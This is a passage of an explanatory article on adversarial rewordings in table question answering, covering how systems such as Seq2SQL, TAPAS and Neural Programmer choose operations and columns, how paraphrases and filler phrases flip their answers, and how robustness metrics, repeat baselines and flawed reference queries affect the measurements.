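# Adversarial questions for table question answering: how rewording a question changes the answer

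## How a system answers a question about a table

Table question answering (table QA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language from a table or database. Medical records, financial data and customer files are mostly stored in relational databases. Getting a figure out of one normally takes SQL, the standard database language, which many people who need the figure have never learned. A table QA system accepts a plain question instead. These systems do well on the usual tests. *Generating Semantically Valid Adversarial Questions for TableQA* (Zhu, Zhou and Xia, 2020) reports that the best of them answered about 90% of questions correctly on WikiSQL, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia tables, which was better than people did.

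An adversarial question is an altered version of a question that should have the same answer but that the system answers wrongly. Researchers write these questions by hand or generate them with programs to test whether a high score comes from understanding the question or from familiarity with one dataset's phrasings.

The record of an invented team is enough to show where the wording matters:

| Year | Coach | Wins | Losses |
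|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Hall | 4 | 6 |
| 1999 | Hall | 6 | 4 |
| 2000 | Ortiz | 5 | 5 |
| 2001 | Ortiz | 7 | 3 |

One of the questions Zhu and colleagues examine is "What is the sum of wins after 1999?" For this table the answer is 12, the 5 wins in 2000 plus the 7 in 2001.

### Operation, column and condition

To get to 12, a system has to determine what to do with the numbers, which column holds them and which rows to include. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, built a system with a separate component for each. The components fill in a SQL query, here `SELECT SUM(Wins) WHERE Year > 1999`, which a database then runs.

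The system applies an operation to the selected cells. It can print, count, sum or average them, or take the largest or smallest. To choose the operation, Seq2SQL turns each word of the question into a vector and scores every available operation using a weighted sum of these vectors, so a few heavily weighted words can determine the choice. Zhong and colleagues justify COUNT in one of their examples by the words "How many". This cue is sensible but unreliable, because "How many" questions can require different operations. "How many wins did the team have in 1998?" is answered by a single cell (4), while "How many seasons did Hall coach?" requires a count (2) and "How many wins did the team have after 1999?" requires a sum (12).

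To choose a column, Seq2SQL encodes every column name and picks the one that best fits the question. The right column is easy to find when the question contains "wins" and the header is Wins, and harder when the user types "victories". Researchers use the term "schema linking" for matching question words to columns, tables and values.

The condition consists of a column, a comparison and a value, such as "Year", "greater than" and "1999". Seq2SQL builds it one word at a time, taking each word from the question, the column names or a short list of SQL terms. The order of two conditions doesn't affect the result, so training that only compares the output with a reference query would penalise some correct queries. Zhong and colleagues first trained this component on the reference queries, then continued training it by running each query it produced and rewarding the outcome. The reward was +1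 for the right result, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for a query that was not valid SQL.

One wrong decision is enough to spoil the answer:

| Query | Wrong decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT SUM(Wins) WHERE Year > 1999` | none | 12 |
| `SELECT COUNT(Wins) WHERE Year > 1999` | operation | 2 |
| `SELECT SUM(Losses) WHERE Year > 1999` | column | 8 |
| `SELECT SUM(Wins) WHERE Year >= 1999` | condition | 18 |
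| `SELECT SUM(Losses) WHERE Year >= 1999` | column and condition | 12 |

A user who cannot see the table has no reason to doubt 2, 8 or 18, because each is a plausible number of wins. Systems do confuse sum and count. Zhu and colleagues had a program reword the question as "How many wins have a year later than 1999?", and SQLova, the text-to-SQL system they were testing, replaced SUM with COUNT, although most of their annotators judged the meaning unchanged. That rewording is clumsy and its meaning is debatable, but SQLova also produced COUNT for "What is the sum of wins in the year later than 1999?", which contains the word "sum".

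The last row of the table shows a different problem, in which two mistakes cancel out. The losses from 1999 onward are 4, 5 and 3, which also add up to 12. A spurious program is a sequence of operations that gives the right answer on one table for the wrong reason. Spurious programs matter most in training, because many systems learn from questions and answers without a reference query. For instance, a training example might ask "How many seasons did Ortiz coach?" and supply the answer 2. Counting any two cells in any one column gives 2, but only 4 of the 24 such pairs in this table lie in Ortiz's rows.

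### Kinds of system

Systems differ in how much of this decision-making a user can inspect, and those that write programs let the user inspect the most. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, Pasupat and Liang (2015) generated many candidate programs for each question and ranked them by features that pair phrases with operations, such as "last" with the operation that finds the maximum. In *Neural Programmer*, Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015) replaced the hand-built grammar with a neural network that selects one operation and one column at each step. For the example question, it could apply "greater" to Year, which leaves the rows for 2000 and 2001, and then "sum" to Wins. Text-to-SQL systems also write programs, translating the question into a SQL query. On WikiSQL they work from the column headers without access to the cells, as Zhu and colleagues point out,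 so they have to guess that 1999 belongs under Year.

A cell selector answers without writing a query. The best-known is TAPAS (Herzig, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), which is built on the language model BERT. It takes in the question and the whole table, picks one column and cells within it, and optionally applies SUM, COUNT or AVERAGE to those cells. For the example, it should mark the cells 5 and 7 and choose SUM. The condition "after 1999" is never written out and affects the answer only through which cells the model marks. TAPAS also has no operation for maximum or minimum, so it must answer a question about the best season by selecting the right cell. To help with this, the model receives each number's rank in its column.

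TAPAS also learns which operation to use without anyone labelling the operations. During training, the model computes every operation and averages the results by their current probabilities. Suppose it has marked the right cells and gives SUM a probability of 0.8, COUNT 0.1 and AVERAGE 0.1. Its provisional answer is 0.8 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 10.4, and the gap between 10.4 and the correct answer, 12, pushes probability toward SUM. The method becomes unreliable when the answer also appears in the table. The answer to "How many wins did the team have in 1998?" is 4, which appears in the right cell but is also the number of losses in 1999 and the number of rows. In such cases, Herzig and colleagues treat the example as a lookup or a calculation, whichever the model currently rates more probable, so training can reinforce an early mistake.

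A sequence-to-sequence model, which turns one string of text into another, doesn't even show which cells it used. In *TAPEX*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) first trained such a model to imitate a program that executes SQL, using automatically generated queries and their results, and then trained it on real questions. The model takes the question and the table as text and writes "12". TAPEX correctly answered 57.5% of the questions in the harder WikiTableQuestions dataset, compared with 37.1% for Pasupat and Liang's parser six years earlier, but its wrong answers don't show which decision failed.

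General-purpose language models now handle much of table question answering. A survey by Zhou, Ma and colleagues, *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), describes models that reason over the table as text and others that write SQL or Python, run it, and revise the code when it returns an error. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) compares systems on the same information laid out in different ways. Text-to-SQL reaches the highest accuracy on clean structured tables but is brittle on noisy ones. Language models are more consistent across layouts, but their best accuracy is lower. Hybrids fall in between overall and often do best when the table is only partly structured.

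### Where the questions come from

Whether a system can handle new wording depends a good deal on the wording it was trained on. Most of the research uses one or more of four datasets.

For WikiTableQuestions, Pasupat and Liang asked crowd workers to write trivia questions about Wikipedia tables. Each worker got one of 36 prompts, such as a request that the question require calculation or contain the word "first" or a synonym. Other workers then answered the questions, and about 69% were kept because at least two people agreed on the answer. The dataset includes the answer to each question but no query for computing it.

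WikiSQL, which Zhong and colleagues released with Seq2SQL, was built in the opposite order. A program generated random SQL queries and turned them into stilted template questions. Crowd workers paraphrased the templates, and two other workers checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning. Zhong and colleagues also discarded paraphrases that were too close to the template. Each query has the three-part form above, with one selected column, at most one operation and some conditions.

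*Answering Complicated Question Intents Expressed in Decomposed Question Sequences* (Iyyer, Yih and Chang, 2016) introduced the SequentialQA (SQA) dataset. Workers split a complicated question from WikiTableQuestions into a series of simple ones that refer back to each other. The workers answered these by clicking on table cells, which rules out counting and arithmetic.

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses databases with several linked tables instead of single tables. Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours writing its questions and SQL queries without templates. To keep the wording clear, they had to avoid vague terms such as "most popular" and questions that needed outside knowledge. The team also spelled out abbreviated column names, changing "stu_id" to "student id", although column names in real databases are rarely this clear.

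| Dataset | Size | A question of this kind about the team |
|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | 22,033 questions, 2,108 tables | How many more wins were there in 2001 than in the first year? (3) |
| WikiSQL | 80,654 questions, 24,241 tables | What is the sum of wins after 1999? (12) |
| SQA | 17,553 questions in 6,066 sequences | Which years did Ortiz coach? Which of those had more wins? (2000 and 2001; 2001) |
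| Spider | 10,181 questions, 200 databases | Where was the coach with the most wins born? (needs a second table of coaches) |

All four keep test tables or databases out of the training data, so a system cannot simply memorise them, but it can still come to depend on how questions are phrased. In *ROBUT*, a benchmark of altered tables and questions, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observed that counting questions in WikiTableQuestions usually start with "how many". Models trained on these questions rely on the phrase and are likely to go wrong when someone writes "what is the quantity of" instead. An ordinary test set will not reveal this, because the same workers wrote the training and test questions, following the same prompts. Zhou and colleagues also worry that WikiTableQuestions may already be in the training data of language models.

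### What counts as an adversarial question

An adversarial question is only a fair test if the old answer is still correct. The changed question is semantically valid if it still asks for the same thing. For WikiSQL, Zhu and colleagues define this to mean that a person can express both questions with the same SQL query. Having the same answer is not enough, because a different question can share it. For the invented team, "What is the sum of losses from 1999 on?" also gives 12. Some cases are borderline. Many people would translate "wins since 2000" as `Year >= 2000` rather than `Year > 1999`, although the two select the same rows in a table of whole years. For human judgements, Zhu and colleagues asked whether both questions use the same columns and rows to get the same answer, and "since 2000" passes that test.

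*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) distinguished two opposite ways a system can mishandle wording. Oversensitivity means changing the answer when the meaning has not changed, as when the user replaces "what is the sum of wins" with "how many wins in total" and gets 2. Overstability means keeping the same answer when important words are removed or changed, as when the user asks for losses after 1999 and still gets 12. Jia and Liang tested for overstability in systems that answer questions about a paragraph by adding a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. The average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to changes in the question itself, including questions about tables. The two faults can have one cause. A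 system that relies almost entirely on "how many" to choose its operation will choose the wrong one when a harmless rewording introduces that phrase, and will also miss a real change elsewhere in the question.

The idea of adversarial examples comes from image recognition, where an attacker alters many pixels by amounts too small to see and the program mislabels the picture. The picture still shows the same thing, so nobody needs to check whether the correct label has changed. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that a reader can see every change to a text. An attacker has to replace whole words, and a replacement may change the question's meaning. In the running example, replacing "after" with "before" makes the correct answer 4, and replacing it with "since", which looks like a near-synonym, makes it 18. A system that answers 18 to "wins since 1999" is correct,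 and an experiment that marks it wrong blames the system for the attacker's mistake. Table questions are especially prone to this problem because a single preposition can decide which rows count.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that people could make many word substitutions that fooled text classifiers without changing the meaning. The best algorithms produced equally natural substitutions but needed far more computation.

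Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they need. A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the error, and therefore which words are worth changing. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs and finds changes by trial and error. Some methods fall in between. One of Jia and Liang's uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers, but not its gradients.

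Jia and Liang, and Zhu and colleagues, present their attacks as a test of whether systems understand language, and most of this research is not about malicious users. Ordinary users produce the same variations, since two people who want the same total will rarely type the same sentence. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) imitates this variety on general benchmarks by drawing a random paraphrase for each question. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 28 of 34 language models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording.

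## Measuring the effect of a reworded question

The simplest test is to measure a system's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, on the original questions and subtract its accuracy on the reworded ones. The difference understates how many correct answers are lost, because the system also gets some questions right only after they are reworded, and these gains cancel some of the losses.

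### One rewording per question

To separate losses from gains, we group the N questions by whether the answer was right before and after rewording. Let *a* be the number right both times, *b* the number right only before, *c* the number right only after, and *d* the number wrong both times.

| Measure | Formula | TAPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | (a + b) / N | 45.6% |
| Accuracy after | (a + c) / N | 38.6% |
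| Robustness accuracy | a / (a + b) | 77.8% |
| Flip rate, among questions first answered correctly | b / (a + b) | 22.2% |

The last column comes from a test by Zhao and colleagues, whose annotators replaced key words in questions from WikiTableQuestions. Multiplying 45.6% by 77.8% gives the share that TAPAS got right both times, and subtraction gives the rest:

| Share of all questions | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
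|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 35.5% | 10.1% | 45.6% |
| Wrong before | 3.1% | 51.3% | 54.4% |
| Total | 38.6% | 61.4% | 100% |

TAPAS lost 10.1 points and gained 3.1, so the net drop of 7.0 points understates the loss. Of the 2,346 answers in the test, about 237 changed from right to wrong and about 73 from wrong to right.

Dividing those 237 answers by all questions gives a flip rate of 10.1%, while dividing them by only the questions TAPAS first got right gives 22.2%. Counting changes in both directions gives 13.2%. Flip rates from two papers are comparable only if the denominators match. Another drawback of robustness accuracy is that it ignores every question a system first got wrong, so it tests a weak system on fewer, and probably easier, questions than a strong one.

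### Several rewordings per question

With several wordings of each question, a tester can also report worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that the system answers correctly in every wording. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if the system answers wording j of question i correctly and 0 if it does not. Then:

- average accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ meanⱼ yᵢⱼ
- worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ yᵢⱼ
- best-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ yᵢⱼ

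Worst-case accuracy stays the same or falls as the tester adds wordings. Suppose each rewording flips a correct answer with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k rewordings flips it is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 10% for one attempt, 19% for two, 41% for five and 65% for ten. This increase comes entirely from the extra attempts, since the system is equally fragile throughout. The same applies to an attack that keeps trying rewordings until one works, so its success rate means little without the number of attempts.

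Real rewordings are not independent, because some questions are much more fragile than others. Suppose instead that the answers to 80% of the questions never flip and the answers to the other 20% flip half the time. The average flip rate is still 10%, but trying five rewordings of each question flips only 19% of the answers.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues found this kind of clustering in language models in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026). They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of math problems (GSM8K and MATH-500), none of which use tables. On GSM8K, which had about eight rewordings per problem, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings, but only 70.0% in every wording. If failures at that average rate were independent, it would have solved about 38% in every wording, so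 the failures must be concentrated on certain problems.

The group's later paper, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gives a way to compare tests that use different numbers of wordings. It defines a question's accessibility, A, as the probability that the model answers a randomly chosen wording correctly. The chance of answering all k wordings correctly is the average of Aᵏ over the questions, and the chance of answering at least one correctly is the average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ. If a model answered c of a question's m tested wordings correctly, the estimated chance of answering all k correctly is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a question with seven right answers in eight wordings, the estimate for five wordings is 21/56, or 37.5%.

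Requiring correct answers to all wordings of a question can rank two models in the opposite order from requiring just one. On MMLU, the average scores of LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B were within 0.1 points of each other. LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead when all five wordings had to be answered correctly and 9.3 points behind when one correct answer was enough. The one-correct-answer score suits a user who can recognise a wrong answer and ask again. Someone who asks a database for a total usually can't, so the all-wordings score is more relevant to table QA.

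### Individual answers behind a stable average

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers changed more often. Faghih and colleagues graded each answer and calculated the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions where the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings.

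Qwen-3 1.7B had the highest mismatch rate on TruthfulQA, 23.1%, but its accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority across wordings. The published rates imply that, across 385 questions, the model lost 22 of its 65 correct answers, about a third, and gained 22 others. These changes account for 44 of the 89 mismatches. In the other 45, the model moved between a wrong answer and declining to answer, which matters to a user but is not a change in correctness. The mismatch rate therefore overstates the changes in correctness by about a factor of two.

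Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation of the test questions cannot fully explain why models fail on reworded ones, since models also answer rewordings correctly after failing on the original. If models had simply memorised the test questions, rewording should mostly hurt their performance.

Multiple-choice exams show a similar pattern. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on the original wording and five paraphrases of each question. On average, a model chose at least two different options for 15–30% of the questions, and the share grew with each added paraphrase. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, still stayed above 0.9 on all six exams, so a leaderboard can remain nearly the same even when many of the models' answers change.

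Consistency alone doesn't prove quality either. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), and some of the weakest gave the same answer however the question was worded. Among larger models, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was +0.79.

### Checking that the question is still the same

All these measures assume that the original answer is still correct for the reworded question. Automatic checks of this assumption are weak and fail in different ways.

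Word overlap is the crudest check. Changing "What is the sum of wins after 1999?" to "What is the sum of wins before 1999?" keeps seven of the eight words but asks for something else, so a high overlap is no evidence that a rewording is valid. A valid rewording such as "Add up the victories in every season later than 1999" shares only two words with the original. Overlap is still useful for finding rewordings that change too little to test anything. Faghih and colleagues used it that way in their first study, discarding candidates that shared 80% or more of their words with the original.

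Embedding similarity compares vectors that represent the meaning of two texts. It can match "victories" with "wins", but it is poor at detecting a changed number. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, showed this with answers to table questions. BERTScore, a common embedding measure, gave 0.83 to a correct answer that put a town's population at 1,375 and 0.81 to an answer that put it at 45,000. Across 175 correct and 175 incorrect answers, neither BERTScore nor SacreBLEU, a word-overlap measure, could separate the two groups. Embedding similarity is probably also poor at distinguishing questions that differ only in a year or a threshold.

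People notice these changes more reliably. Zhao and colleagues found that a language model had changed "the 1900's" to "the nineteenth century", which is a hundred years earlier. But a person who sees only the two questions can miss an ambiguity that the table creates. Wolff and Hulsebos repaired a benchmark question that asked where a measuring station was, because the data gave both its county and its latitude and longitude.

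Rewordings that change a question's meaning lower worst-case accuracy most, because one wrong answer is enough to fail the question. After the overlap filter, Faghih and colleagues had one language model judge whether each rewording kept the meaning and a second check that each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the outcome for 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If the other 7.6% were all invalid and randomly distributed, 47% of problems with eight rewordings would have at least one invalid rewording. GPT-4.1's worst-case score of 70.0% is therefore probably too low.

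A stricter filter supports that suspicion. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each rewording, agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-Mini, but stayed near 12.7% for GPT-3.5. They conclude that their findings still hold with the filter. That is true of the weaker models, but about a third of GPT-4.1's apparent instability and about half of GPT-4.1-Mini's disappeared.

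### Scoring the answers

Exact-match scoring can reject a correct answer because its form differs from the stored reference, such as "12 wins" instead of "12". A valid rewording that changes only the form of the answer can therefore produce a false flip.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity of language models comes from how their answers are scored. They put the same questions into 12 templates with differently worded instructions. On a science exam, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when a standard automatic method scored the model by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead.

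This is strong evidence against rigid scoring, but it is weaker evidence that wording is harmless, because the templates changed only the instructions, not the questions. Individual answers also changed more than the average suggests. Human graders checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the exam questions, and for 14% of them, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template.

Language-model judges also make mistakes. The judge that Wolff and Hulsebos tested on table answers rejected 4.2% of the correct ones and accepted 0.8% of the incorrect ones. If such errors are random, a perfectly robust system would appear to lose 4.2% of its correct answers.

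Text-to-SQL researchers mostly use execution accuracy, which compares the result of the generated query with that of a reference query. It can be too strict, since a query that returns the right columns in another order may fail, as *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out. It can also be too lenient, because two different queries can return the same rows, or no rows, on a small database. For the invented team, the correct query sums wins after 1999 and returns 12, but a query that sums losses from 1999 on also returns 12. If a rewording pushed a system from the first query to the second, the change would not register as a flip. Adding a 2002 season with 8 wins and 2 losses would expose the error, because the correct query would then return 20 and the other would return 14.

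*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) took queries that had passed the official test on BIRD, a large text-to-SQL benchmark, and automatically searched for a small database on which each query and its reference query gave different results. The top system's score fell from 71.3% to 57.8%. Only part of this drop came from wrong queries that had passed by luck. In a sample of 50 of the differing queries, the system was at fault in 26% of cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the others, the reference query was wrong.

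Errors in the references are common. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), Jin, Choi and colleagues had SQL experts audit two benchmarks. They found faults, including ambiguous questions, in 52.8% of the examples in a BIRD subset and 62.8% of those they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider. They then corrected 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 systems, some of which moved up or down the ranking by as many as nine places. One rose from seventh to first as its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%.

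A faulty reference query can make an improvement look like a loss, or vice versa. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. A system that makes the same mistake is marked correct. If a clearer wording then leads it to leave out kindergarten, the scorer records a change from correct to wrong. Comparing the system's two answers with each other avoids the need for a reference, but it doesn't show whether the change was an improvement or a loss.

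### Repeating the original question

Many language models choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so they may answer differently when asked the same question again. If a model always gets the same 80% of questions right and gets each of the other 20% right half the time, its accuracy is 90%, but it will get only 85% of questions right on both of two runs. Its robustness accuracy is therefore 85/90, or 94%, even with the wording unchanged. A fair test needs a repeat baseline, which applies the same measure to two runs of the original wording.

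In their later paper, Faghih and colleagues ran this comparison with four models and three sets of questions. Each question had seven wordings, and the models answered each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, two answers by Qwen-3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to different wordings, an increase of 10.6 percentage points. The increase was statistically clear in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the other combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

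Even with random choice turned off, so that the models always took the most probable next word, repeated runs differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases because of small variations in how the software computes. *Same Question, Different Answers* used this setting and attributed all the variation to wording. Mismatch rates of 2% or 3%, like those of the strongest models on GSM8K, are therefore hard to interpret without a repeat run.

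The same doubt applies to one of the best-known results on table questions. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 200 questions for each type of change, at a temperature of 0.7, and did not report how often its answers changed when the same question was repeated. Its robustness accuracy on word-level changes was 93.7%, or about five lost answers in 200, a loss that random variation alone could produce.

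## Models that answer without reading the important words

Neural Programmer always uses the operation and column it rates most probable, so repeating a question gives the same answer. In 2018, Mudrakarta and colleagues used it to find out which question words determine the answer. Adding phrases such as "in not a lot of words" to the questions cut its accuracy from 33.5% to as low as 3.3%.

The model is small and old, trained on 11,321 questions in about a day on a single graphics card, so its failures don't show how well current language models perform. They are still worth studying in detail because the program the model writes can be compared with the question word by word.

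### Four operations and four columns

Mudrakarta and colleagues tested the version that Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016), in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, adapted to WikiTableQuestions. It runs for exactly four steps and picks one of 15 operations and a column at each. It can count rows but has no operation for adding numbers, so it cannot total the wins after 1999. A question it can handle is "Who coached the year with most wins?" For the invented team the answer is Ortiz, who coached the seven-win season of 2001:

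| Step | Operation | Column | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reset | none | all four rows selected |
| 2 | reset | none | all four rows selected |
| 3 | max | Wins | only the 2001 row selected |
| 4 | print | Coach | Ortiz |

"Reset" selects every row again, and it fills the spare steps when a question needs fewer than four.

Before the model reads the question, a simple program also looks for phrases that match the table and adds special tokens to the question when it finds them. It also supplies column priors, numbers that indicate which columns the matches point to. This help matters because the model cannot tell rare words apart: it replaces every word that occurs fewer than ten times in the training questions with the same "unknown" token.

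### Integrated gradients

An attribution is a score for how much a question word contributed to a model's output. Mudrakarta and colleagues calculated these scores with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had introduced a year earlier in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The ordinary gradient fails as a measure of contribution when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output rises in step with its input from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1.

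Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline, an input that carries no information, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the question in numerical form, x′ is the baseline, and F is the probability the model assigns to one of its choices, such as "max" at step 3. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the full question. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. Each word is represented by many numbers, so its score is the sum of their scores. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 points along the path are enough to bring the result within 5% of its exact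 value.

For Neural Programmer, the baseline was an empty question with the column priors set to zero and the table unchanged. The scores therefore measure how the question affects the probability when the table stays the same. They always sum to F(x) − F(x′), the probability with the question minus the probability without it.

This can be checked on one of the published examples, "which nation earned the most gold medals?" At step 3, Neural Programmer chose "first", which takes the first selected row:

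| Input | Score for choosing "first" |
|---|---|
| Column priors | +1.96 |
| gold | +0.98 |
| most | −0.62 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| earned | −0.28 |
| medals | −0.23 |
| which | −0.21 |
| Column-match token | −0.10 |
| the | −0.09 |
| Total | +0.99 |

The question raised the probability of "first" by 0.99. The word "most", which calls for a maximum, counted against choosing "first", but "gold" and the column priors outweighed it. The answer was correct only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. With an empty question, the model would have chosen "max", the right operation, but on the column of total medals.

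Attribution scores depend on the method used to compute them. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, while another respectable method splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective. The scores also don't show how words interact. They are best used to choose which words to change, since changing the words and checking whether the answer changes gives stronger evidence.

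### Five words and an empty question

Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked vocabulary items by how often each received the highest score in a question. They then kept only the top-ranked items in the questions and measured accuracy. The model retained more than half of its original accuracy with the column priors and just five items: "many", "number", "after", "total" and the token for a match with the table.

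When "How many seasons did Hall coach?" is reduced to "many" and a match token, the token still identifies Hall's rows and "many" suggests counting them, which gives the correct answer of 2. In Neelakantan and colleagues' own analysis, programs that only select matching rows and count them produced 22.1% of the correct answers, and programs that select and print produced another 17.5%. The match token and the priors probably carry much of the information in the deleted words. The result is good evidence that the model makes little use of the rest of the sentence, but it also shows that many questions in WikiTableQuestions can be answered with little of it.

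An empty question is a more extreme test. The model still writes a program for it, which Mudrakarta and colleagues call the table's default program. They list the defaults for 320 tables:

| Default program | Tables | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| reset, reset, max, print | 109 | sports |
| reset, previous, max, print | 68 | medal tallies |
| reset, reset, first, print | 29 | player rankings |
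| reset, most frequent entry, first, print | 25 | awards |
| 16 other programs | 89 | various |

The second program applies "previous" to the whole table, which moves the selection up one row and so drops the last row. The model seems to have learned this step from its training tables. The step is useful when a medal table ends with a row of totals. But the model chooses it based on column names such as "gold", "silver" and "bronze", not the entries, so it also drops the last row when that row is an ordinary country.

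With the real questions, 36.9% of the operations the model selected matched those in the default program. Mudrakarta and colleagues take this to mean that the model relies significantly on the table. But most correct programs end in "print" and many include "reset", so a model that read every word would also match the defaults some of the time. Without an estimate of that overlap, readers cannot treat 36.9% as the share of choices that ignored the question.

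### Filler that changes the answer

The attributions also showed which words trigger which operations. Some of the links make sense, such as "most" with "max" and "least" with "min", but others don't, such as "not" with "next", "last" and "min", or "same" with "next" and "most frequent entry". Mudrakarta and colleagues built short phrases from these misleading triggers and attached them to the beginning or end of every validation question. They wrote the phrases by hand, whereas later attacks use gradients to choose replacement words automatically. As a control, they added phrases whose words had low attribution scores.

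| Added phrase | Accuracy, phrase at start | Accuracy, phrase at end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| "if its all the same" | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| "in not many words" | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| "one way or another" | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| Control: "please answer" | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| Control: "do you know" | 31.2% | 29.5% |

None of these phrases changes the right answer. Adding "in not a lot of words" to the end of the question did the most damage, reducing the model's correct answers by at least 70%. Every phrase, including the controls, did more harm at the end than at the start. The model reads from left to right and relies heavily on its internal state after the final word, which probably gives late words more influence.

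The model answered only 3.3% of questions correctly in every attack version, compared with 27.1% in every control version. Comparing these worst-case accuracies is slightly unfair because each question had eight attack versions and only four control versions. But the first two attack phrases alone, which also give four versions, reduced accuracy to 5.6%, so the number of versions explains very little of the gap. The controls also show that not every superfluous phrase confuses the model as badly as the attack phrases do.

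Mudrakarta and colleagues also deleted stop words (common words such as "the", "at" and "is") from the questions the model had answered correctly. Overall accuracy fell to 28.5%, which means that about 15% of the correct answers became wrong. One of the failures was "what ethnicity is at the top?", where "at" had triggered the operation "next". People who are used to search engines often leave such words out, so this test is closer to ordinary use than adding phrases is.

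Mudrakarta and colleagues chose the words to delete by hand to avoid removing important ones like "after", but their list includes "from", "to" and "only". Removing "from" turns "How many wins from 1999?" into "How many wins 1999?", which many readers would take to be about a single season. Some of the answers lost after deletion may therefore have been lost because the question's meaning changed.

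### One cause for two faults

Neural Programmer is overstable, because its answer can stay the same when most of a question's words are removed, and oversensitive, because adding a few words that carry no meaning can change it. A simplified model with made-up weights shows how a model can be both. It chooses between the largest and the smallest value by adding up the weights of the question's words. "Most" adds 2 points to the largest, "not" adds 3 points to the smallest, and all other words add nothing.

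For "Who coached the year with most wins?", the model gives the largest value a score of 2 and the smallest a score of 0, so it answers Ortiz. Adding "in not a lot of words" changes the scores to 2 for the largest and 3 for the smallest, so the answer becomes Hall, who coached the four-win season of 1998. Replacing "coached" with "photographed" in the original question doesn't change the scores, so the model still answers Ortiz, although the table has no information about photographers. Both mistakes happen because the model gives too much weight to words that shouldn't matter and too little to words that should.

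The training data help explain how such weights arise. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, counted 9,671 different words in the 14,152 training and validation questions. Only 10% of those words appeared more than ten times. Neural Programmer replaces rare words with the unknown token, so it cannot tell most of the vocabulary apart. The words it sees often enough to learn from are mainly general ones such as "many", "the" and "not", so these words determine the operation whether or not they are relevant.

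The evidence on tables is stronger for oversensitivity than for overstability. Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subjects of questions about images with unrelated ones, and the model they tested gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had first answered correctly. They did not run this test on questions about tables.

### Right answers from wrong programs

Wording is only part of the problem. In the invented team's table, at least three spurious programs, which are right for the wrong reasons, answer "Who coached the year with most wins?" correctly:

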